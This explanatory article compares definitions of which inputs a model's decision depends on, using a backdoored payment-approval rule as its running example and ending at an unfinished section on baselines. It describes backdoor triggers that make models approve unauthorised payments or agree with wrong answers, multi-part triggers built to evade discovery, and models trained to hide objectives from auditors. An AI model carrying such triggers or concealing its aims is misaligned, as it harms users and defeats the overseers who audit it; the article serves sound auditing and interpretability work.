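# Competing definitions of which inputs a model's decision depends on

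## What it means for a decision to depend on an input

A machine-learning model maps an input to an output, for example a loan application to a yes or a no. An input feature is any part or property of the input whose influence is in question. It can be a column in a spreadsheet, a pixel, a word, or a concept such as the applicant's gender. Researchers have several exact definitions of what it means for a decision to depend on a feature, and for some decisions these definitions give different answers.

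*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks an applicant's credit score only if the applicant is a man, and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and the bank rejects her. An auditor investigates a model for behaviour that its developer or user does not know about, and would want to know whether the decision depended on Alice's gender or on her credit.

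Suppose a bank rejects all women without checking their credit, and rejects men only if they fail a credit check. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. She would also have been rejected if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither gender nor credit counts under the usual "but for" test, where a feature matters if the outcome would have differed without it. SHAP, a popular tool that divides a model's output among its features, tends to split responsibility roughly evenly between the two. The theory of actual causality, which spans philosophy and AI, picks out gender. It holds fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, and under that condition she would have got the loan if she had been a man.

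Urbaniak and colleagues treat that last answer as the intuitive one, and most people would probably agree. But it depends on the order of the bank's checks. The rule "approve if male and creditworthy" fully describes which applicants the bank approves, and it treats the two features alike. A bank that checked credit first, and gender only for applicants who passed, would make the same decisions, but by the same reasoning, Alice's credit would be to blame. An auditor who can only submit applications and see the decisions cannot tell the two banks apart.

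### A rule small enough to check by hand

Take an assistant that handles payment requests. It approves a payment if someone has authorised it (A), or if a certain phrase (P) and a certain company name (N) both appear in the request:

approve = A OR (P AND N)

P and N together form a trigger, an input condition, often rare, that makes a model switch to a different behaviour. Without the trigger, the assistant approves authorised payments and refuses the rest, as its owner expects. The triple (A, P, N) describes an input, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. In case 1, (0,1,1), the payment is unauthorised, but the trigger makes the assistant approve it. In case 2, (1,1,1), the payment is authorised and also contains the trigger. In case 3, (0,0,0), the payment is unauthorised and has no trigger, so the assistant refuses it.

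The logical notions of sufficiency and necessity help describe these cases. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if, with those features held at their actual values, the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. In symbols, for a rule f and an input x, the set S is sufficient when f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z, where the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take theirs from z. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, reserve the term "sufficient reason" for a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the decision, which is easier to test.

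| Case | (A, P, N) | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Necessary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1,1) | approve | {P, N} | P and N |
| 2 | (1,1,1) | approve | {A} and {P, N} | none |
| 3 | (0,0,0) | refuse | {A, P} and {A, N} | A |

In case 2, the authorisation and the trigger would each have been enough for approval, so changing any one feature doesn't change the decision. The decision is overdetermined, and no feature is necessary for it. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) separates three questions about a decision, which have different answers in case 2. The reason for the approval is the whole condition "A, or else P and N". Either A alone or P with N would guarantee the approval. The smallest changes that would reverse it are removing both A and P, or both A and N.

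Necessity and sufficiency also come in degrees. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) measures a condition's sufficiency as the share of inputs meeting it that get the outcome, and its necessity as the share of inputs with the outcome that meet it. Five of the eight possible payment requests are approved. If all eight have equal weight, the full trigger's sufficiency is 1, because both requests that contain it are approved, and its necessity is 0.4, because it is present in only two of the five approvals. Authorisation has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.8. If the trigger appeared only once in 100,000 requests in real use, while authorised payments were common, its sufficiency would still be 1 but its necessity would be close to zero.

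### What one has to settle before measuring anything

Machine learning research repeatedly uses four definitions of dependence. A counterfactual test changes a feature and checks whether the decision changes. A Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution to the output over all orders in which the features can be added. Ablation removes a feature, or replaces it with a neutral or random value, and measures the change in output. Gradient attribution computes a score from the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The last three give each feature an importance score, which represents how much the decision depended on it.

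Applying any of these definitions requires prior choices, which published results do not always state. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of importance scores, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method in the family relies on assumptions, and that when two methods disagree, it usually makes little sense to ask which is correct until those assumptions are stated.

Saying which features a decision depends on requires deciding what counts as a feature. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines a model whose trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which the model reads as the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Deleting these tokens one at a time is a different experiment from deleting the whole phrase. Some triggers have no fixed tokens. The triggers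 planted in the roughly 800 models of *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) include the single token "pls" and a statement of the year, but also a Gen-Z style of writing and a prompt's being about a certain famous person.

Treating concepts as features avoids that problem but creates another, because someone has to choose how to edit the concept. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models screen job candidates and varied the candidate's gender by swapping pronouns, changing the name Neil to Neila, or adding an explicit marker such as "male Director". They report that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the edit.

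Another choice is the baseline, the input or distribution of inputs with which the actual input is compared. Common baselines, in Sarpong and Commey's list, include all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of an image. The choice of baseline can determine whether there is a difference in output to explain. For example, the model approves case 1 but refuses an empty request, (0,0,0), so comparing the two gives a difference to explain. If the baseline is instead a routine authorised payment, (1,0,0), both outputs are approvals, and a method that divides the difference among the inputs will assign them amounts that sum to zero.

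Changing features together can also have a different effect from changing each alone. In case 3, adding either the phrase or the company name alone leaves the refusal in place, but adding both produces an approval. Conversely, under Darwiche and Hirth's rule (X AND Y AND Z) OR (NOT X AND NOT Y AND Z), when all three features are present, changing any one of them flips the decision, but changing X and Y together does not. Watson and colleagues therefore evaluate sets of features, although the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

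### This case, the average case, some possible case

A claim about dependence also needs a scope. A decision depends on a feature *in this case* if changing the feature would change the decision on the input at hand. A model depends on a feature *somewhere* if changing the feature would change its decision on at least one admissible input. In case 3, the refusal does not depend on the phrase, but the assistant depends on the phrase somewhere, because changing it would change the decision in case 1.

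The two are logically connected. According to *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), if a protected feature (one that should play no part, such as gender in lending) appears in some but not all of the sufficient reasons for a decision, that decision is unbiased but the classifier is certain to make a biased decision on another input. The same reasoning applies to the phrase, which in case 3 belongs to {A, P} but not to {A, N}. The sufficient reasons for one harmless refusal therefore prove that the decision on some other input depends on the phrase. But someone has to list those reasons, and checking that a set is sufficient means confirming that no combination of the other features changes the decision, including the combination that fires the trigger.

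The average effect lies between these two claims. Changing P flips the payment decision exactly when A is absent and N is present, which holds for a quarter of the eight possible inputs. If half of real requests lack authorisation and the company name turns up independently in one request in a thousand, the share is one in 2,000. Averages can also hide dependence when changes in opposite directions cancel. Arcuschin and colleagues count a concept as influential only if adding it turns significantly more rejections into approvals than approvals into rejections, or the reverse. This is a sensible test for a systematic preference, but it would miss a concept that flipped a thousand decisions each way, so it is a poor test for dependence somewhere.

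The choice of what counts as "admissible" also affects how much dependence we find. If we edit inputs more freely, we will find more dependence, some of it only in inputs that no user would ever send. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, the edits occasionally produced unlikely combinations, such as an applicant with a Hispanic-coded name and a Hindu affiliation.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

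Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about models by the three levels of causal claim that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Their running example is a chatbot that refuses some prompts. An association is an observed pattern, such as the chatbot refusing prompts that mention weapons more often than other prompts. An intervention is a change that the experimenter makes, such as removing the mention of weapons from a batch of prompts to see whether the refusal rate changes. A counterfactual concerns one past event. If the chatbot gave a harmful answer to a prompt, for example, a counterfactual claim is that it would have refused had the prompt mentioned weapons. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next.

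For a fixed rule such as the payment assistant, an intervention is enough to establish the counterfactual, because rerunning the rule on the edited request shows what it would have done. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so an answer may change between two runs on the same input. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) deals with this by withholding one piece of information, sampling several answers without it, and counting how many match the answer that the information supports.

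Most mistakes come from inferring the effect of an intervention from an association. If the company in the payment example sends its requests only on Fridays, unauthorised approvals will be associated with Fridays, although the rule does not involve the day. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tested an automated investigator on image classifiers built to rely on known attributes, and the investigator made this kind of error. One classifier responded to benches that were wooden or stood on a beach. The investigator reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, presumably because such benches are often wooden. It found both attributes in four of the five classifiers that required both, but in only one of those for which either attribute was enough.

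Even a clean intervention does not show whether the model relied on an input internally. In case 2, the trigger is present and satisfies its half of the rule, but removing it does not change the decision. *Did the Model Use That?* therefore separates dependence from internal reliance. Information that supports an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence, whatever the model did with it internally.

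### What an auditor is looking for

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a model with a trigger as one that follows a conditional policy, where the output comes from a target distribution if the trigger T is in the input and from a baseline distribution otherwise. The payment rule fits this definition exactly, since it approves every payment when the trigger is present and only authorised payments when it is absent. Its two-part trigger is also realistic. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks on language models that plant several triggers and activate only when all of them appear, which makes accidental discovery much less likely.

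Khilar's example shows how little ordinary use reveals about a model. The model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. But when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with the wrong suggestion. In a successful attack of this kind, the model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly all prompts with the phrase, while its accuracy on other prompts stays unchanged at about 88%. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so an auditor searching for the trigger would face about 5.8 × 10^18 four-token strings, and the auditor does not know that the trigger has four tokens.

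Papers differ in what else they assume the auditor knows. Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and cannot be sure that a trigger exists. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not even assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about.

A hidden objective is an aim or preference that steers a model's decisions and that the model does not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess when questioned. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations, while others, such as secret loyalty to a country, may appear only when a relevant subject comes up. An objective is not part of the input, so an auditor who works from inputs has to detect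 it through the input features it makes the model respond to, such as which country a question concerns.

A decision can depend on a feature that nobody thought to test. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions even though the finances were identical. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Most bias tests start from a predefined list of categories, so they will find this effect only if religion is on the list.

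## Counterfactual dependence: changing the input and watching the decision

On the counterfactual view, a decision depends on a feature if and only if changing the feature would change the decision. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because the decision would not have happened but for the feature. For a rule f, an input x and a feature i, the decision f(x) depends on i when there is some other value v of that feature for which

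f(v; x_rest) ≠ f(x)

where x_rest means that every other feature keeps its actual value. If a feature is simply present or absent, there is only one other value to try, and the test takes one extra run of the model.

This definition's main advantage is that its answers are easy to check. Someone who claims that the assistant would have refused a payment if the request had lacked phrase P can delete P and run the request again. Nobody can tell from an importance score of 0.3 what the model would do with a particular edited request. The test also needs fewer conventions than importance scores do. It requires a list of features and their possible values, but no rule for dividing credit and no average over a distribution of inputs. It also gives people what they usually want from an explanation, such as what would have got a rejected applicant the loan or what the owner of a misbehaving model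 should filter out.

Even researchers who find the test too narrow tend to accept its positive results, so the dispute is mostly about features that fail it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three more elaborate definitions of causation and proves that whatever passes the but-for test is a cause under all three. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks one can at best show that a definition is useful.

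The payment assistant approves a request if it has a valid authorisation (A) or if both parts of the trigger (P and N) are present. A feature passes the but-for test if it is necessary for the decision, meaning that changing it alone would change the decision. In case 1, where (A, P, N) is (0,1,1), P and N each pass. In case 2, (1,1,1), no feature passes, so the test, taken literally, implies that the approval of a payment with a valid authorisation and a working trigger depends on nothing. In case 3, (0,0,0), only A passes, because changing P or N alone would not get the request approved, although changing both would.

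### When two causes are each enough

Case 2 is overdetermined because the authorisation and the trigger are each enough for approval. In Halpern's standard illustration, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so neither is a but-for cause, even though the fire clearly had a cause.

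In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair that keeps the but-for test but applies it under changed circumstances. If the arsonist had stayed at home, whether there was a fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) places Pearl's approach in a philosophical project associated with David Lewis, who tried to analyse causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise.

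For a rule with only inputs and an output, their original definition comes down to this. A feature's actual value is a cause of the decision if there is some set W of other features, and some setting of W, such that

- with W at that setting and the feature at its actual value, the decision stays as it was;
- with W at that setting and the feature changed, the decision changes.

If W is empty, the definition reduces to the ordinary but-for test. The full definition also covers intermediate steps between input and output, and requires that a cause contain no superfluous features.

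In case 2, if P is removed, the assistant still approves because of A. It refuses if A is then removed too, so A is a cause. If only A is removed, the assistant still approves because of the trigger. It refuses if either P or N is then removed, so P and N are also causes.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. A feature's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the decision depend on the feature. A feature that is not a cause scores 0. In their example of an election with eleven voters, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. Each feature in case 2 needs one other change and scores 1/2.

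Each score measures how far away the nearest situation is in which the feature would have been decisive. The scores are not shares of a total, and they add up to 1.5 in case 2 and to 2 in case 1, where P and N each score 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a score of 1 can make the system fail by itself. Similarly, if no feature scores above 1/2, an auditor knows that changing any single feature won't change the decision.

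Some evidence suggests that people assign credit in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of findings from the social sciences, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of players counted triangles in a game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. These results are a good reason to use the measure when explaining a decision to people, but they have little bearing on which features a model is sensitive to.

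Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knows. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an auditor who knew that exactly one of ten phrases had caused an approval, but had no idea which, could assign each phrase a degree of blame of 1/10. The phrase that caused the approval would still have a responsibility of 1, and its degree of blame would be lower only because the auditor didn't know which phrase it was.

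### Which backgrounds count

A definition that lets the background change must specify how much it may change. The original definition allowed too much, as shown by an example with exactly the same form as the payment rule. In Halpern's version, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't fire it, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. Loading B's gun had nothing to do with the death, but the original definition counts it as a cause because it would have been decisive if B had fired and C had not.

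For the assistant, the matching request is (1,1,0), an authorised payment that contains the phrase but not the company name. The trigger is incomplete, so the approval is due entirely to the authorisation. Under the original definition, which Chockler and Halpern build on, the phrase is still a cause of the approval, with a responsibility of 1/3. Halpern and Pearl fixed this in 2005 by requiring the decision to stay the same when only some of the background changes are made. The phrase fails this test because the assistant refuses the request if the authorisation is removed and the company name stays absent, even with the phrase present.

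Halpern's 2015 version is stricter and simpler. It lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them, and a cause may consist of several features. In case 2, the causes are the pairs {A, P} and {A, N}, since changing both members of either pair reverses the approval. Each single feature is only part of a cause, whereas in case 1, P and N are each causes on their own. Halpern considers this distinction between the two patterns an advantage of his version.

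In Case 3, the phrase and the company name are both absent. The 2001 and 2005 definitions still count the absence of the phrase as a cause of the refusal, with a responsibility of 1/2, because that absence would have been decisive if the name had been there. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, the assassin has already decided not to poison it, and the person survives. Most people would deny that the antidote was a cause of the survival. To avoid this result, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are and disregard any test that relies on a situation less normal than the actual one.

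Disregarding abnormal situations makes sense when explaining a refusal to a customer, who will not care about a strange phrase that nobody used. It would be a serious mistake in a search for triggers, because requests that contain both P and N are abnormal almost by design, and the rule would hide the trigger.

The results also depend on which steps of the process the description includes. Suppose the assistant's code looks for an authorisation first, and searches for the trigger only if it finds none. Let T be 1 if the search ran and found the trigger, and 0 otherwise. In case 2 the search never runs, so T is 0. If we hold T at 0 and remove A, the assistant refuses, so under Halpern's 2015 definition A is now a cause by itself, and P and N are no longer part of any cause. If the code searches for the trigger first, the result is the reverse. The Old Boys' Club Bank example raises the same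 problem. Halpern treats this dependence on the description as an advantage, because whoever includes the mechanism presumably cares about it. An auditor who sees only requests and decisions has to settle for the symmetrical answer.

### Sets that fix a decision and sets that can flip it

Logicians have reached similar definitions without referring to causes. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use two kinds of explanation. An *abductive explanation*, their term for a sufficient reason, is a minimal set of features that fixes the decision. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can flip the decision while the other features stay the same.

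| Case | But-for features | Minimal sets that fix the decision | Minimal sets that can flip it | Responsibility of A, P, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (0,1,1), approve | P, N | {P, N} | {P}, {N} | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2: (1,1,1), approve | none | {A}, {P, N} | {A, P}, {A, N} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3: (0,0,0), refuse | A | {A, P}, {A, N} | {A}, {P, N} | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

Each list of sets determines the other. A set that flips the decision must include at least one member of every set that fixes it, because any fixing set left intact would preserve the decision. In case 2, a flipping set must therefore include A and either P or N. The minimal flipping sets are the smallest sets that meet this requirement. Likewise, the minimal fixing sets are the smallest sets that include at least one member of every flipping set, so the two lists mention the same features.

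Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one of these sets. All three features are relevant in case 2, although none passes the but-for test, and A is irrelevant in case 1. In the request (1,1,0), the only set that fixes the approval is {A}, so the phrase is irrelevant, as common sense suggests. For a model described only by its inputs and output, the minimal flipping sets are exactly the causes in Halpern's 2015 definition, so a feature is relevant exactly when it is part of a cause. Legal theory has a similar definition in Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) compares this test with the Halpern–Pearl approach.

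Relevance is a stable notion, and Huang and Marques-Silva use it as the standard for criticising Shapley values. But it applies to one decision at a time. Their example is the rule (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃), in which x₂ determines the output when x₁ is 1, and x₃ determines it when x₁ is 0. On the input (1,0,1), x₃ is therefore irrelevant, but if x₁ changes to 0, x₃ determines the output.

The same thing happens with the payment assistant. In an ordinary authorised payment, (1,0,0), the authorisation alone fixes the approval, so neither part of the trigger is relevant. An auditor could compute every minimal set for a million such payments and find no sign of the trigger. The auditor could find a sign of it in the ordinary refusal in case 3, because the trigger would have changed that decision.

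### From one case to every admissible input

The but-for test extends to sets of features. A set S matters to the decision on x if some admissible input z gives f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x), where the features in S take their values from z. Running the single-feature test on every admissible input shows whether the model depends on that feature anywhere.

Case 3 shows how the two extensions fit together. Adding both the phrase (P) and the company name (N) to (0,0,0) flips the decision. If the name is added first, the request becomes (0,0,1) and the assistant still refuses. Adding the phrase then makes it approve, so the phrase is an ordinary but-for cause on a request that already contains the name. The same reasoning applies to any minimal flipping set. Changing all but one of its members leaves the decision the same, because no smaller part of the set can flip it, so changing the last member must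 flip the decision.

If every combination of features is admissible, a feature that is relevant to any decision passes the simple but-for test on some input. The test therefore works as a definition of whether the model depends on a feature for any input at all, although it misses features that are overdetermined in a particular case. In principle, an auditor could find the trigger by changing one feature at a time, but it is hard to choose a request on which the change has an effect.

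A single pair of inputs that differ only in one feature but get different decisions proves that the model depends on that feature. But proving that it never does requires either reasoning about the model's internals or checking every admissible input, and even 30 yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible inputs.

### Unrealistic edits

An edit can produce an input unlike those the model receives in use. Deleting a word may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Setting a loan applicant's income to zero while leaving a large tax bill in place describes a person who is unlikely to exist. If the decision changes, this may be because the model handles unusual inputs badly, which reveals little about how income affects ordinary decisions.

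One reply is to limit the test to realistic inputs. Chockler and Halpern describe a version of their definition with a list of "allowable" settings, and show that the list can change the result. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the tester may consider a situation in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock misses, Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1. But Billy's aim is perfect in the story. If the list excludes that situation, the tester has to imagine that Billy doesn't throw either, which is one more change, and Suzy's responsibility falls to 1/2.

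Limits on the inputs can also undermine the argument from the last section. Suppose the phrase and the company name come from the same letterhead, so that genuine requests contain both or neither. Then (0,0,1) is not admissible, and the two parts of the trigger affect the decision only when they change together. A tester who changes one feature at a time will miss this effect.

The opposite reply is that the model's response to a strange input is still a fact about the model, and an important one if somebody can send that input. Which reply is better depends on the purpose of the test. An explanation of a loan refusal can reasonably compare the applicant only with people who could exist, but a search for a trigger should allow any input an attacker could type.

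### Too many combinations

The computation needed to test sets of features grows quickly with the number of features. If each word in a 100-word request is a feature, there are 100 single deletions, 4,950 pairs, and about 1.27 × 10^30 sets in all. Chockler and Halpern cite results by Eiter and Lukasiewicz showing that deciding whether something is a cause under the original definition is NP-complete, even with yes-or-no variables, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder still when variables can take more values.

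Typical cases can be easier than the worst case, though. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) reports that researchers have built a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to compute the causes of faults in physical systems controlled by software. This requires a formal description of the system that is small enough to search, which a large language model is unlikely to have.

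A tester can also start with the smallest sets and work upwards. In case 3, the tester first finds that adding A alone flips the decision, and finds the trigger only by going on to test pairs. A trigger with five parts would take much longer to find, and a tester who stopped at pairs would wrongly conclude that there was no trigger. The search takes far longer still when nobody knows which words to try.

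### Edits that change more than one thing

The definition assumes that one can change a feature and leave the rest alone. This is easy with columns in a spreadsheet but often hard with concepts in a text. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every available change to a text's sentiment also changes its topic, no experiment with those texts can separate the effects of the two. Similarly, changing a job candidate's name from Neil to Neila changes the apparent gender, but it also replaces a common name with a rare one.

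The usual remedy is to make the same change in several ways that have different side effects. Arcuschin and colleagues varied gender through names, pronouns and explicit markers, and all three edits moved Claude Sonnet 4's decisions in the same direction. An unusual name can't explain the effect of a pronoun, so gender is the most plausible common factor. The size of the effect varied with the edit, which suggests that the existence of a gender effect is better defined than its size.

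Some concepts, however, are connected by definition. An edit cannot change a person's sex without also changing either the sex they are attracted to or their sexual orientation. In such cases the tester has to choose what to hold fixed, as courts have had to do.

### The test in court

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" sex. The leading discussion of those words is the Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, lost his job shortly after joining a gay softball league, and sued. The Court took "because of" to mean but-for causation, and said the way to test for it is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

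The Court then applied the test to a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and otherwise alike. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause. This comparison holds attraction to men fixed and lets sexual orientation vary. Holding orientation fixed instead would compare a gay man with a lesbian, and an employer who fires both treats them alike. The employers argued that they treated the two groups equally, but the Court rejected this defence because the statute protects individuals. An employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has discriminated twice, even though it treats men and women the same on average.

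The Court also explained that a decision can have several but-for causes. If an employer fires every woman who supports the Yankees but no men who do, a fired woman lost her job because of her sex, even though her choice of team mattered too. The employer's rule has the same form as the assistant's trigger, which requires both P and N, and each is a but-for cause in case 1.

Since 1991, Congress has also allowed an employee to win a Title VII case by showing that sex was a "motivating factor". The Supreme Court noted that an employer can sometimes be liable under this standard even if sex was not a but-for cause. An employer with two sufficient reasons to dismiss someone, one of them unlawful, makes an overdetermined decision much like the assistant's in case 2.

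The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) shows that the result of a counterfactual test can depend on the details of the edit. A Tennessee law bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, but allows the same drugs for some other conditions, such as precocious puberty. The majority and the dissent both discussed a girl who wants treatment for unwanted facial hair, which the law permits. The dissent argued that if you change her sex to male, the law forbids the same drugs for the same purpose, so sex is a but-for cause. The majority answered that changing the patient's sex does not settle the boy's diagnosis, and that he can have the drugs for precocious puberty but not for gender dysphoria. It concluded that sex was not a but-for cause, though it left open whether the reasoning of *Bostock* applies outside Title VII. The two sides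 agreed on what the law does in each situation but disagreed about which boy is the right comparison.

European law gives counterfactuals a more modest role. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and what it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

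The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The ruling allows counterfactuals as one way to explain a decision but does not require them.

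The explanation must also let the person understand which of her data the agency used, and a list of single changes that would have got her the contract may not show this. If either of two entries in her file was enough on its own for the refusal, correcting only one would not have changed the decision. The list would therefore omit both entries unless it also included combined changes.

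## Shapley values: dividing a decision among its inputs

Shapley values would attribute part of the decision to each of those two entries in the credit file. The method adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each feature changes the output when added. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to decide how much each player should get when several earn a sum by working together. When researchers apply it to a model, the features are the players and the output is the sum to divide.

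### The formula

Write F for the set of all n features, and v(S) for the output we expect if we know only the values of the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of i, meaning the change in output when i joins the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and n! orders in all. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 if i comes first, 1/3 if it comes last, and 1/6 for each single feature that could come before it.

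The model needs a value for every feature, so computing v(S) also requires a way to fill in the features outside S. The simplest way is to copy their values from a fixed baseline. For the payment rule, A OR (P AND N), we use the empty request, (0,0,0), as the baseline.

In case 2, (1,1,1), we start from the empty request and add the authorisation, the phrase and the company name in each of the six possible orders. The authorisation turns the refusal into an approval if it comes first or second, because neither the phrase nor the name has any effect alone. If it comes last, the phrase and the name together have already produced the approval. The authorisation therefore makes the difference in four of the six orders and scores 2/3. The phrase makes the difference only in the order name, phrase, authorisation, so it scores 1/6. The name also scores 1/6, because it makes the difference only in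 the order phrase, name, authorisation.

In case 1, (0,1,1), whichever part of the trigger comes second completes it, so P and N score 1/2 each. A scores 0 because it has the same value in the request as in the baseline.

### Why this formula and no other

Only Shapley values divide the total in a way that satisfies four particular axioms. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) give a reason for wanting each axiom to hold when dividing a prediction.

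- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, so the features account for all of it.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set of other features get the same score. Different scores for the same contribution would be inconsistent.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v, whichever features it joins, gets 0.
- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two models. This lets people explain a random forest, which averages many decision trees, one tree at a time.

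The payment rule shows how the axioms determine the scores. With 1 for approve and 0 for refuse, the rule equals A + PN − APN. In case 2, with the empty baseline, each of these three terms rises from 0 to 1. The first term depends only on A, so A gets the whole 1. Symmetry splits PN into 1/2 for P and 1/2 for N, and splits APN into 1/3 for each feature. By linearity, A scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, while P and N each score 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Any rule with yes-or-no features is a sum of such products, so the axioms allow only one set of scores.

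Linearity is the most disputed of the four. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that other divisions are possible without it. One gives each dummy feature its own value and splits the rest equally among the other features. In case 2 that would give A, P and N 1/3 each. So the result that the authorisation counts for four times as much as the phrase depends on linearity. Linearity is easy to justify for a random forest but harder for a single yes-or-no rule. The game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, whom Kumar and colleagues quote, describe linearity as "mathematically convenient".

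### Credit for joint and redundant causes

The best reason to use Shapley values is that they give sensible answers in cases where the but-for test doesn't. In case 2, no feature passes the but-for test, but Shapley values give all three some credit, with the most going to the authorisation because it can secure the approval alone. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also gives all three features credit, but it gives each of them 1/2, so it doesn't distinguish the authorisation from the phrase, which can't secure the approval alone.

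In case 1, P and N both pass the but-for test, and treating each as responsible for the whole approval would count it twice. Shapley values divide the approval between them. Unlike the results of counterfactual tests, Shapley scores always add up to the quantity explained, so a reader who sees the ten largest scores for a model with 500 features can work out how much the other 490 contribute together.

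Kumar and colleagues doubt that people want explanations of this kind. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which beetles grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. Lipton argues that people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with splitting the outcome among all three. But for a beetle with both mutations, and a baseline with none of the three conditions, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, the ranking Lipton would expect. The objection is stronger for a beetle with only one mutation, since the values are then 1/2 for the mutation and 1/2 for the temperature.

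### The baseline changes the answer

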